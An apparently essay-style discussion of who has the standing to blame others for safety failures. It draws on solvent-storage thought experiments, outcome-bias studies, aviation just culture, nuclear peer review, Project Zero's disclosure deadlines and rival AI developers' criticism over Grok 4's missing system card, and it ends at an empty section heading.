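Ray describes a man called Rowdy whose party guests trespass on a neighbour's land and damage her fence. The community's elected representative, Spokesperson, suspends some of his privileges and demands that he make amends. Most members have never disturbed the peace, but Spokesperson cares little for the community's rules. She encouraged Rowdy to hold the party and supplied the sound system. If she blamed him on her own behalf, he could reply that she was just as bad. But she is acting for the community, and Ray thinks Rowdy has no grounds to complain about answering to its members, although they might be wise to elect somebody else.

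In a second version, every member of the community has held similar parties and encouraged Rowdy to hold his. He can now say he doesn't have to answer to people as bad as he is. This suggests that representatives inherit the standing of those they represent.

If so, a press officer with a poor record can deliver her firm's criticism as long as the firm's record is good. If a firm has ignored a rule for years, hiring a safety director with a spotless career does not entitle it to criticise others for breaking that rule. She can still criticise other firms in her own name, and so can an engineer who objected in writing when his employer broke the rule. An engineer who willingly approved the breach is less entitled to do so, whichever firm he now works for.

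A chief executive is harder to classify, because her decisions make up much of the firm's record. She also has more freedom than Spokesperson, who was carrying out a community policy. If she chooses which competitor to condemn and how harshly, the firm's good record does not fully answer a complaint about her own record.

A trade association raises a further problem because its members' records may differ. Ray treats standing as a matter of degree and considers two ways to derive a group's standing from that of its members. One uses the median member, and the other uses an average that gives some members more weight. Suppose that six of an association's eleven members follow a rule and five ignore it, but the five produce 80 per cent of the industry's output. If following the rule counts as 1 and ignoring it as 0, the median is 1, which is full standing, but the average weighted by output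 is 0.2. Ray does not say which method is right. The association could avoid the problem by naming the members it is speaking for.

### What makes it true that a firm would have done the same

Daniel had to guess how he would have behaved in Ruth's office. It is often easier to find out how a firm would behave, because its conduct depends heavily on rules, incentives and past decisions that an auditor can inspect.

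Imagine two firms that store a flammable solvent in tanks. At one, no tank may stay in use after its inspection date, and the site engineer can close a tank without asking the sales department. At the other, the sales director can postpone an inspection, and his bonus depends on how much solvent the firm sells. He has postponed four of the last five inspections that fell due while a customer was waiting. If another customer were waiting, the second firm would very likely postpone the inspection again.

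Past decisions are usually better evidence than rules, since a firm can have a manual that nobody follows. But past decisions can also mislead. The first firm may have kept to its rule only because its engineer is stubborn, and may abandon it soon after she retires. A claim about what a firm would have done therefore has to specify when, and who was in charge.

The Symmetry View and the Asymmetry View often agree about firms even where they would disagree about people. Suppose a firm's board approves a policy of postponing inspections whenever a customer might otherwise leave. On Isserow's account, a person shows a fault by resolving to do wrong, even if the occasion never arises. If the same is true of firms, this firm has shown its fault before it postpones any inspection. The two views still disagree about a firm that has no such policy but would give in under the same pressure.

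### Ten firms and one accident

Suppose that ten firms store the solvent, and each knowingly skips the yearly inspection of its pressure valves, because closing the tanks for a week would send customers to a competitor. Each firm then has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion during the year. If the explosions are independent of one another:

- the chance that no firm has one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent;
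- the chance that at least one firm does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent;
- the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent.

Suppose one of the ten firms has an explosion and the other nine condemn it for skipping the inspection. They skipped theirs too, for the same reason, so nobody has to work out what they would have done. Only resultant luck separates them from the tenth firm, as it separated the two girls who planned the same cruelty. Even the Asymmetry View therefore denies them standing to criticise it, unless they have since changed their ways.

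The case is less clear if a firm missed the inspection because the date dropped out of its calendar. The firm didn't choose to miss it, so on Isserow's rule it may not have shown a lack of commitment. But forgetting counts more against a firm than against a person, because a firm can pay somebody to keep track of dates. If its managers knew that nobody was keeping track of inspections and left things that way, they did make a relevant choice.

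The nine firms' clean safety records are weak evidence that they did the inspection. If skipping it carries a 10 per cent risk of an explosion each year, a firm that skipped it every year for ten years would still have a 35 per cent chance of never having had one. A single safe year is even weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all firms skip the inspection, and that doing it cuts the yearly risk to 1 per cent. If a firm has an explosion, the probability that it skipped the inspection rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If it gets through the year safely, the probability falls only to 48 per cent. An outsider therefore has good reason to suspect the firm that had the explosion, but almost no reason to trust the others.

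An eleventh firm has always inspected its valves. It sells on long contracts that allow for a week's closure each spring, so it has never had to choose between inspecting them and keeping a customer. On the Asymmetry View, it may blame the tenth firm unless it has shown a lack of concern for safety in some other way. On the Symmetry View, its standing to blame depends on whether it would have skipped the inspection if it had sold solvent on the same terms as the others.

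All ten firms that faced the pressure gave in. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a run of results when nothing else is known, gives the eleventh firm an 11 in 12 chance of giving in too. The rule leaves out anything else we know or could find out about that firm. If its site engineer can close a tank over the sales director's objections, and has done so when it was expensive, the estimate should be much lower.

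The reason the firm has these contracts also matters. If it accepted a lower price to leave time for inspections, it resembles Hanna's Jimmy, who avoids driving past the McDonald's, and its caution should not count against it. If it inherited the contracts from a previous owner and has never thought about inspections, its clean record is weak evidence of how much it cares.

### Why the lucky firms may not notice their own fault

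If ten firms take the same risk and only one has an explosion, the other nine will probably judge that firm by the explosion. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life, but which kills 8 per cent of patients. Given the same information about the risk, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

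The students judged 140 pairs of cases that differed only in outcome. They rated the decision higher after a success in 44 per cent of the pairs and higher after a failure in 9 per cent. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, but outcomes had affected their own ratings.

What the physician knew can be unclear in medical cases, so another experiment used gambles. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

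Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. On the scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of them thought that the outcome should count, so many people may not regard judging decisions by their results as a mistake. The study used a single medical story, and the effect may be larger or smaller for firms.

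An exploratory result from Aiyer and colleagues is relevant to the claim that anyone would have done the same. They asked whether most people in the situation would go ahead with the operation, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small, but it suggests that a bad outcome makes a common decision look less common. After an explosion, people may therefore underestimate how many other firms were skipping the inspection.

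Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't already know it. So an explosion is good evidence for an outsider that a firm skipped its inspection. The nine firms cannot use this defence if they already know that the tenth skipped the inspection and what risk it ran, because the explosion then adds no evidence about its decision.

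The nine firms may also misjudge themselves. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different. If the firms think the same way, they will regard the year they skipped the inspection as one in which nothing went wrong.

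In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a manager at one of the lucky firms could know that the risk is 10 per cent and still worry about it less each year.

Near misses lead to complacency in some cases and to precautions in others. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) try to explain why in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. The explosion at the tenth firm might alarm the other nine into inspecting their valves. But if they conclude that the tenth firm was unusually reckless, they will have less reason to think the same could happen to them.

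### The critic who helped to create the pressure

Some critics never skipped an inspection themselves but made it harder for others to carry one out. Suppose a large paint manufacturer buys most of the tenth firm's solvent. The manufacturer threatened to switch suppliers if deliveries stopped for even a day, knowing that the firm had to stop deliveries to inspect its valves. After the explosion, the manufacturer condemns the firm for putting profit before safety.

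G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) is the best-known discussion of this kind of critic. It starts from a 2003 radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asks whether Israel was in a position to condemn Palestinian terrorism. He distinguishes two retorts to a critic, that the critic does similar things and that the critic helped bring about the wrong. A later paper with the same main title argues that Cohen himself lacked the standing to voice his condemnation of Israel, because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger.

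The paint manufacturer has no tanks, so the tenth firm cannot accuse it of skipping the same inspection. But the firm can say that the manufacturer helped cause its failure. Ray would treat the manufacturer's complicity as a special case of hypocrisy, because the manufacturer showed its lack of concern for the wrong by culpably taking part in it. He also thinks that blaming without standing is worse when the blamer is complicit. On this view, if one of the ten firms had started skipping inspections to undercut the others, it would have a stronger duty than the rest not to blame the tenth.

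The word "culpably" matters because a firm can add to the pressure without doing anything wrong, as a rival did if it cut its prices because it had found a cheaper way to make solvent. Small contributions also don't always show a lack of concern. In Ray's example, Alice wants a presidential candidate to win but fails to vote because she has a minor errand to run. She may still be committed to the candidate. Similarly, a customer who bought a single drum of solvent from the cheapest supplier probably keeps its standing.

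Todd's example of the undercover officer, who gives an order that he hopes the soldier will disobey, supports this emphasis on the critic's attitude. If the manufacturer did not know that its deadlines left no time for inspections, and would have relaxed them if told, it contributed to the accident without being indifferent to safety. It may be angry that nobody told it.

As Yaure words the condition, complicity makes blame inappropriate only if the critic has not made adequate efforts to put it right. The manufacturer could start putting its complicity right by writing a week's closure into its contracts.

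The tenth firm's retort is a limited defence. The firm could have refused the deadlines or told the manufacturer what they meant, and the people hurt in the explosion have the same claim against it whoever set the deadlines. A public safety inspectorate could probably also hold the firm to account, even if it had carelessly let all ten firms postpone their inspections. Like Spokesperson, the inspectorate would be acting for people who had no part in the wrong, though those people would also have good reason to complain about the inspectorate.

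### If every firm keeps quiet

Suppose the nine lucky firms recognise that they have no standing to blame the tenth, and so say nothing. Their silence could allow preventable explosions. If all ten keep skipping the inspection, they can expect an average of one explosion a year. If they all start inspecting their valves, and this cuts each firm's risk to 1 per cent, they can expect an average of one every ten years, and the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 65 to about 10 per cent.

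The nine firms could still explain how the valve failed and warn others who use the same kind, without blaming anyone. They know more than most outsiders about why inspections get skipped. They also have a selfish motive for keeping quiet, because any discussion of the tenth firm's inspections may lead customers to ask about theirs. A firm that says it is in no position to criticise may simply be trying to avoid those questions.

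A firm cannot tell other firms about near misses that its own staff don't report to their managers. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes an analysis of problems during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Near misses were less likely to appear in reports when the safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when NASA put more emphasis on safety over other goals.

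Silence also prevents the firms from solving the problem together. A firm that closes its tanks alone may lose customers, but if all ten close for a week each year, customers cannot switch to one that skips the inspection. Ray discusses ten commuters who can stop an attack on another passenger only if they all act together. On one view of such cases, each commuter has a duty to help organise the others. If the same is true of the firms, each has a reason to speak even if it has behaved no better than the rest.

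In another version of Ray's case, three commuters try to organise a rescue and the other seven refuse. Ray thinks the victim would hold the seven responsible, not the commuters as a group. Similarly, if three of the solvent firms proposed a common inspection week and the others rejected it, it would be unfair to say that the industry did nothing. The three would still have skipped their own inspections, but they would have started to put that right.

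The first firm to admit that it skipped the inspection risks losing customers to a competitor that also skipped it and kept quiet. The ten firms could reduce this risk by publishing their inspection records on the same day, so that customers could compare them all.

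## How safety-critical professions treat a peer's failure

The ten solvent firms had no agreed way to talk about a failure they shared. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and software have one, because people in these fields cannot wait for a critic who never makes mistakes. Each field has rules or settled practices about who may criticise a peer, who must be told the facts, and whether to assign blame.

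### The substitution test

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason points out that an airline learns about most errors only if its staff report them, and staff who expect punishment keep quiet. But he also rejects a blanket amnesty, because staff would find it unjust if someone who worked drunk went unpunished. He wants what he calls a just culture, in which people trust that they can report errors safely and also know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Under a similar definition from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, organisations with a just culture do not punish front-line staff for decisions that match their training and experience, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

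To help decide when blame is appropriate, Reason uses a test that he credits to Neil Johnston. It involves imagining someone in the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in place of the person who erred. Given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time, would the substitute probably have acted differently? If not, Johnston thinks blame only hides faults in the system and punishes one of its victims. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same kind of thing. If they could not, he considers blame inappropriate.

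These two questions set different standards. An air traffic controller may think she probably would not have misread a call sign, but be unable to rule it out. Hardly anyone can be sure of never making a slip, so Reason's question, taken literally, would clear nearly everybody. Answering it also requires people to predict their own conduct, and the Cornell students in the daffodil study predicted their own conduct less accurately than other people's. A panel of peers would probably do better to ask what a typical colleague would have done.

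The substitution test comes late in Reason's decision tree for judging culpability. The assessor takes each unsafe act separately and asks roughly these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it was sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, culpability is high, though a medical reason lowers it.
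3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. If they were not, the system induced it.
4. Would a comparable colleague have made the same error? If not, the assessor looks for deficiencies in the person's training, selection or experience. If there were any, the system largely induced the error. If there were none, the person may have been negligent.
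5. If a colleague would have made the same error, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests a need for training or counselling.

Reason illustrates the second question with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard an instruction to descend to 7,500 feet and set the autopilot for 5,000, about 300 feet below the level of the airfield. The aircraft came out of the cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and only the captain's prompt action prevented a crash. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that cause drowsiness. Reason thinks this was clearly wrong, but less blameworthy than taking drugs for pleasure.

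The fourth question matters for the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would not have wired the signal box as he did, so he fails the substitution test. But he had largely taught himself, and nobody had trained or supervised him adequately. Reason therefore puts most of the responsibility on the system. Reason estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

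The test is about whether someone deserves blame, not about who has the standing to blame him. It also largely avoids the problem of the critic who would have done the same. If the members of a panel honestly conclude that they would all have made the error, they clear their colleague, and nobody has to ask whether they were entitled to blame him.

### When everyone has the same bad habit

Suppose every mechanic at an airline inspects a certain bracket from the floor, although the manual says to climb up and feel for cracks. Any substitute from the same hangar would have done the same, so the substitution test seems to clear all of them, however dangerous the habit is, even though being common does not by itself excuse a fault.

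The order of Reason's questions partly answers this objection. Mechanics who know what the manual requires, and could easily do it, fall under the third question, as do the solvent firms that knowingly skipped their inspections, so the assessor never reaches the fourth. But Reason also observes that short-cuts can become automatic, so people no longer decide each time to break the rule. SKYbrary's *Safety and Justice* tells assessors to apply a "Routine test" first if the person did not know or understand the rule, or decided that it did not apply. It treats people who knew the rule and did not care as reckless. If a breach is routine, the assessor has reason to investigate how the hangar operates as well as what the mechanic did.

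Much also depends on who counts as a comparable colleague. In one passage Reason requires the substitute to be well motivated as well as competent, which excludes people who would make the error because they do not care. A British Airways order to flight crew, which Reason quotes, set a stricter standard. It reserved discipline for rare cases in which an employee took risks that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training and experience would have taken. A prudent mechanic might climb the ladder even if nobody else does, so this standard handles a shared bad habit better than a prediction of what colleagues would do. But a panel drawn from the same hangar may sincerely regard its own habit as prudent, so somebody from outside has to take part.

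Later versions of the tree have the same weakness. The Finnish transport regulator Traficom asks whether the person had shortcomings in training, selection or experience compared with the peer group, which cannot reveal a shortcoming the whole group shares. A guide by NHS Improvement, for England's health service, also includes the substitution test, followed by a question about mitigating circumstances. When staff have misused substances or fallen ill, it calls for a wider investigation into whether anyone could have noticed and dealt with the problem earlier. This is a useful safeguard because the inquiry continues after the question about the individual has been answered.

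Defenders of the test can say that it is right to clear the mechanics, since doing so directs attention to the managers who let the habit spread. This is convincing for employees but much less so for whole companies, which have no employer above them to correct the problem. If one solvent firm passes the test because the other nine would have done the same, only a regulator or an agreement among the firms can change the practice.

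### Reporting without punishment

Airlines also separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Reason describes how this worked in the 1990s. Pilots could report incidents to NASA, which had no authority over them. Its staff removed the names and destroyed the original report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish pilots, waived fines and licence suspensions for those who had reported a violation to NASA within ten days. The violation had to be inadvertent and could not involve a crime or accident, and the pilot needed a clean record for the previous five years. In 1995 NASA received more than 30,000 reports.

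British Airways required its crews to report safety events under their own names, but invited them to add a confidential questionnaire about the human side of the event. It also scanned flight recorders for unusual events. If an event looked serious enough, a union representative discussed it with the crew without telling managers who they were.

Reports at British Airways more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Reason treats these figures as signs of success, and they suggest that crews trusted the system. They are weaker evidence that it made flying safer, because many other things could have changed in those years. Reason also cites a Swedish study in which a reporting scheme for workplace incidents produced more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in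 accidents.

Under these schemes, everybody in the industry can learn what went wrong, but few people learn who did it. A pilot who would have made the same error can therefore discuss it freely, without being asked to condemn anyone.

### Telling patients about another doctor's error

A doctor cannot always discuss an error without naming the colleague who made it. *Talking with patients about other clinicians' errors* (Gallagher, Mello and colleagues, 2013) discusses what clinicians should do when they discover that another clinician has harmed their patient. In one example, which Mount Sinai reproduces, a woman has palpitations. Her internist has read two heart tracings as normal and attributed her symptoms to a probable valve problem and anxiety. A specialist now caring for her thinks the tracings show atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The internist,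 who sends the specialist many referrals, politely disagrees and blames noise from his old machine. Two cardiologists immediately see atrial fibrillation in the tracings. The internist then asks the specialist to transfer the patient to his care.

Doctors have several reasons to say nothing in such a case. Gallagher and colleagues mention embarrassment, lack of confidence in their ability to handle the conversation, and mixed messages from hospitals and malpractice insurers. Finding out what happened is also harder when the error is somebody else's. The specialist was not in the room when the internist read the tracings. She may also depend on his goodwill, and she has probably misread a tracing herself.

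Professionals sometimes stay silent about a peer's error. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, discusses a case in which staff at a specialist hospital did not tell a child's parents about an error made elsewhere. Its commentary points out that the parents would certainly want an explanation and cites evidence that clinicians are reluctant to criticise one another.

The guidance nonetheless puts the patient first. According to a summary of the 2013 article in Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centres, patients have a right to know what is happening to them, including any errors in their care. The malpractice insurer MagMutual adds that patients should not have to search for this information, and that a clinician's duty to them outweighs her anxiety about an uncomfortable talk with a colleague.

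This ranking is easy to defend. Most of the reasons for silence concern the doctor's comfort or income, while the patient needs the facts to decide about her treatment. Uncertainty is a better reason, but it justifies staying quiet only until the doctor has investigated. The specialist's own record doesn't change what the tracings show, though it may affect her tone, because someone who has made the same mistake has little excuse for sounding superior.

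Clinicians are supposed to discuss a possible error with each other before anyone talks to the patient. Gallagher, whose advice Today's Hospitalist reports, describes three possible outcomes. If the two doctors agree that there was no error, the process stops. If they agree that there was one, they decide which of them will tell the patient. If they disagree, as the specialist and the internist do, Gallagher says the hospital should step in, because it is ultimately responsible for ensuring that patients learn about errors, whoever made them. He recommends coaches who can help colleagues discuss an error without becoming defensive.

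Talking to the colleague first is fair to him, since he may know something relevant that the other doctor does not. It is also risky, because two doctors who both sometimes misread tracings share an interest in deciding that there was no error, and the patient is not there to object. It would therefore be safer for someone from the hospital to review the cases in which colleagues agree as well as those in which they disagree.

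So a treating clinician may raise a peer's error, and the patient must hear about it if it harmed her. Neither requires blaming the peer. Without being indignant with the internist, the specialist can tell the woman that he read her earlier tracings as normal when they showed atrial fibrillation, and explain what this means for her treatment. A hospital can discipline him separately if it wants to.

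### Nuclear operators behind closed doors

American nuclear operators kept their criticism of each other inside the industry. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, are frank with the managers of the plant they visit, and INPO keeps their findings confidential.

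In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in safety after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The title refers to the operators' position after the accident, when a second one at any plant might have ruined them all. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to want the others' faults found and corrected. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling, so few operators could have claimed to be much better than the one at Three Mile Island. If only companies with good records had been entitled to criticise, the reviews could hardly have begun.

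The operators also had an advantage over the solvent firms because most of them were regional monopolies at the time, so they could report honestly about a plant without losing its customers to a competitor. Confidentiality further reduced the risk of being honest, because a manager who admitted a problem to visiting engineers did not expect the press to report it.

The effect of the reviews is harder to judge. Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the companies put pressure on each other but weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became. Regulation changed at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident forced both federal officials and the industry to write much stricter operating standards, so any improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone.

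Some critics disputed that oversight had improved. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. The charge is against the regulator, not INPO, so it does not directly contradict Rees. If it was right, the public depended even more on INPO's reviews, which it could not read.

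The main objection to confidential peer review, as practised by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is that outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were frank. A reviewer whose own plant is due for inspection next year has some reason to be gentle. In medicine, the person who has been or may be harmed has the first claim to the facts. People who live near a reactor have a similar interest in its faults, but they have to trust that the visiting engineers were as frank as INPO believes. Confidential review is easiest to defend when a competent regulator with access to the same plants publishes its own findings.

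### Publishing a rival's flaws

Google's Project Zero searches products made by Google and other companies for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. It reports each one privately to the company responsible and later publishes the technical details in nearly every case. For years it gave companies 90 days to release a fix.

In January 2015 the team published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before the fix was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Microsoft complained that the decision "feels less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". It argued that most customers cannot protect themselves until an update arrives, and that some flaws take much longer to fix than others. It also said that attackers almost never exploit privately reported flaws before a fix is out, but more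 often exploit flaws that are published before the fix. Microsoft thought it would be wrong for its own researchers to look for flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date, and then publish.

The comparison between private and public reports is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft's policy allowed it to publish a warning about an unfixed flaw in another company's software if attackers were already using the flaw. Flaws that become public early will therefore include some that attackers were already using before publication. Google Project Zero (2019) offers a different sort of evidence. It recalls that its researchers had let companies set the timetable for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came.

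Microsoft objected to how Google criticised it, not to Google's right to criticise. It admitted that no software is perfect and did not say that Google's was just as bad. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft itself of hypocrisy, saying that it had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier and was now complaining when Google did the same. Even if that was true, the two days could still have mattered to Microsoft's customers.

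Google seems to have recognised this. A month later, Google (2015) introduced a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a fix, which would have covered Microsoft's case. It also applied Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of its research, promised to treat all vendors equally, and said it expected others to hold Google to the same standard.

### The current deadlines

Project Zero replaced these rules on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes the details 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also ended the grace period, so a fix planned for two days after the deadline would once again come too late. Companies no longer get an extra month to distribute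 a fix before the details are published.

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists the exceptions to the 90-day deadline. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy. The team may publish sooner if others have already revealed the details or if the affected company asks it to. Hardware flaws may occasionally get more time. The deadline does not depend on a flaw's severity.

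Project Zero's main reason for shortening the period is that AI models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a fix almost immediately. This affects both sides of the old argument with Microsoft. In 2019 Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that turning a published report into a real attack takes a lot of work. If AI does more of that work, publishing becomes more dangerous. But secrecy is also less useful, because someone else is more likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Project Zero accepts that delay still has some short-term value, so it is shortening the period in stages.

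The companies it consulted feared that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, or push companies to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. Some might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to burn out. ITPro also reports that the AI company Anthropic is cutting its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

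A fixed publication date leaves less room for bias between rivals. Under the old rules, Project Zero often had to negotiate with companies over whether they had really fixed a flaw or qualified for more time, and each decision was a chance to favour a friend or embarrass a competitor. When the date depends only on the day the flaw was reported, publishing the flaw implies no judgement about how hard the company tried to fix it. The team still criticises companies, but in separate essays that readers can weigh for themselves.

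### Whether Google gets the same treatment

Project Zero's stated policy is to report flaws to Google in the same way as to any other company, and to give Google no early warning of flaws in other companies' software that Google uses. The team admits this can be "a little awkward at the office sometimes".

Google's early record was good. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, compared how companies had dealt with flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 and that they had since fixed:

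| Company | Flaws fixed | Share fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |

The averages combine products with different fix times. Google releases fixes for its Chrome browser quickly, but fixes for its Pixel phones took 72 days on average, slightly longer than the 70 days for Apple's iPhones. Only six of the flaws were in Pixel phones, so that comparison is rough.

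More recently, Google has been slow to fix flaws in its Pixel phones. On 20 June 2025 Project Zero reported a flaw in a Pixel driver called BigWave, and published it when Google had not fixed it after 90 days. The fix reached phones on 6 January 2026, 200 days after the report. Google Project Zero (2026) also criticised the handling of a second flaw, in audio software made by Dolby, which an attacker could exploit without the phone's owner doing anything. It had been public for 82 days before Google fixed it on Pixel phones, and Samsung had fixed it 54 days earlier. A later Pixel flaw with the same security impact as the BigWave flaw got a higher priority, and Google Project Zero reports that the fix took 71 days.

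Anyone can check whether Project Zero is shielding its employer, Google. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team says publicly, within about a week, that it has reported a flaw. According to The Record, the notice gives the company, the product and the dates but leaves out technical details that would help an attacker. Three of the first six entries concerned Google's BigWave. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Pixel or Android products. The oldest dated from 17 March.

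This record reflects badly on Google's phones, but it is evidence that Project Zero is fair. On Fritz and Miller's account, hypocrites are not disposed to blame themselves as they blame others, but Project Zero publishes Google's failures on the same terms as everyone else's. Google looks worse on the commitment account, because a company that leaves flaws open for more than seven months may not care enough about fixing them promptly. Neither account gives a reason to withhold the facts about a flaw in an iPhone.

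Equal deadlines do not guarantee equal scrutiny, because the team chooses which software to examine. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline on that November list, 33 had gone to Apple and three concerned Google products. Schoen says the choice of targets depends almost entirely on individual researchers, and one productive search can yield a dozen flaws in a single component. Even so, Apple could reasonably ask why its software gets so much more attention.

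Google also follows a different timetable when outsiders find flaws in its products. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of at least $10,000, but it will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw. The policy sets no date for publishing flaws that remain unfixed. Outside researchers can still set their own deadlines for publishing, and Google asks only for reasonable notice. But Google publishes its rivals' unfixed flaws after 90 days, and it could promise to do the same with every serious flaw that outsiders report in its own products.

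## Rival AI developers on each other's safety failures

AI developers criticise each other mostly on social media, without agreed rules like those of the airlines or Project Zero. The closest rivals are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Murgia writes in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that a group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought AI needed a more responsible steward. She observes that each company believes it should be trusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed. They also compete for staff, customers and investors, so each has several reasons to find fault with the other.

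### The missing report on Grok 4

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes how it tested a model for dangers and what it found. Shortly before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes him saying he had not wanted to post about a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless".

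Their own employers had also fallen short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* points out that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with how they released models, but said that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not.

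Whether this was the same fault depends on whether a developer's duty is to test a model, to publish the results, or to publish them on time. Marks may have been wrong about xAI's testing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

OpenAI had also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report. It defended this by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. xAI could not say that about Grok 4. Google published its report, but late. xAI also published one in August, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4, so its failure now looks more like Google's than it did in July. Barak and Marks could not have known then that xAI would publish a report.

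xAI had also given its word. Nolan reports that it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in promising to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. So all these companies fell short of the same value, openness about danger, but xAI fell further short when its critics spoke. It had published nothing about its most capable model.

Barak and Marks were also speaking for themselves, not for their employers. If OpenAI had issued Barak's words as a company statement, xAI could fairly have brought up GPT-4.1. Marks preempted this retort by including Anthropic among the companies with problems, which suggests he would hold his own employer to the same standard. Barak did something similar when he said that Grok's "companion mode" took the worst problems "we currently have" with emotional dependence and amplified them.

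Readers could check the main charge themselves by looking for the system card, so they did not have to trust either man. Hendrycks was right to answer by disputing a fact. The timing is a better reason for caution, because the criticism followed a public scandal. People tend to judge a decision more harshly after a bad outcome, even though the report would have been missing whether or not the model behaved well.

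### Testing each other's models by agreement

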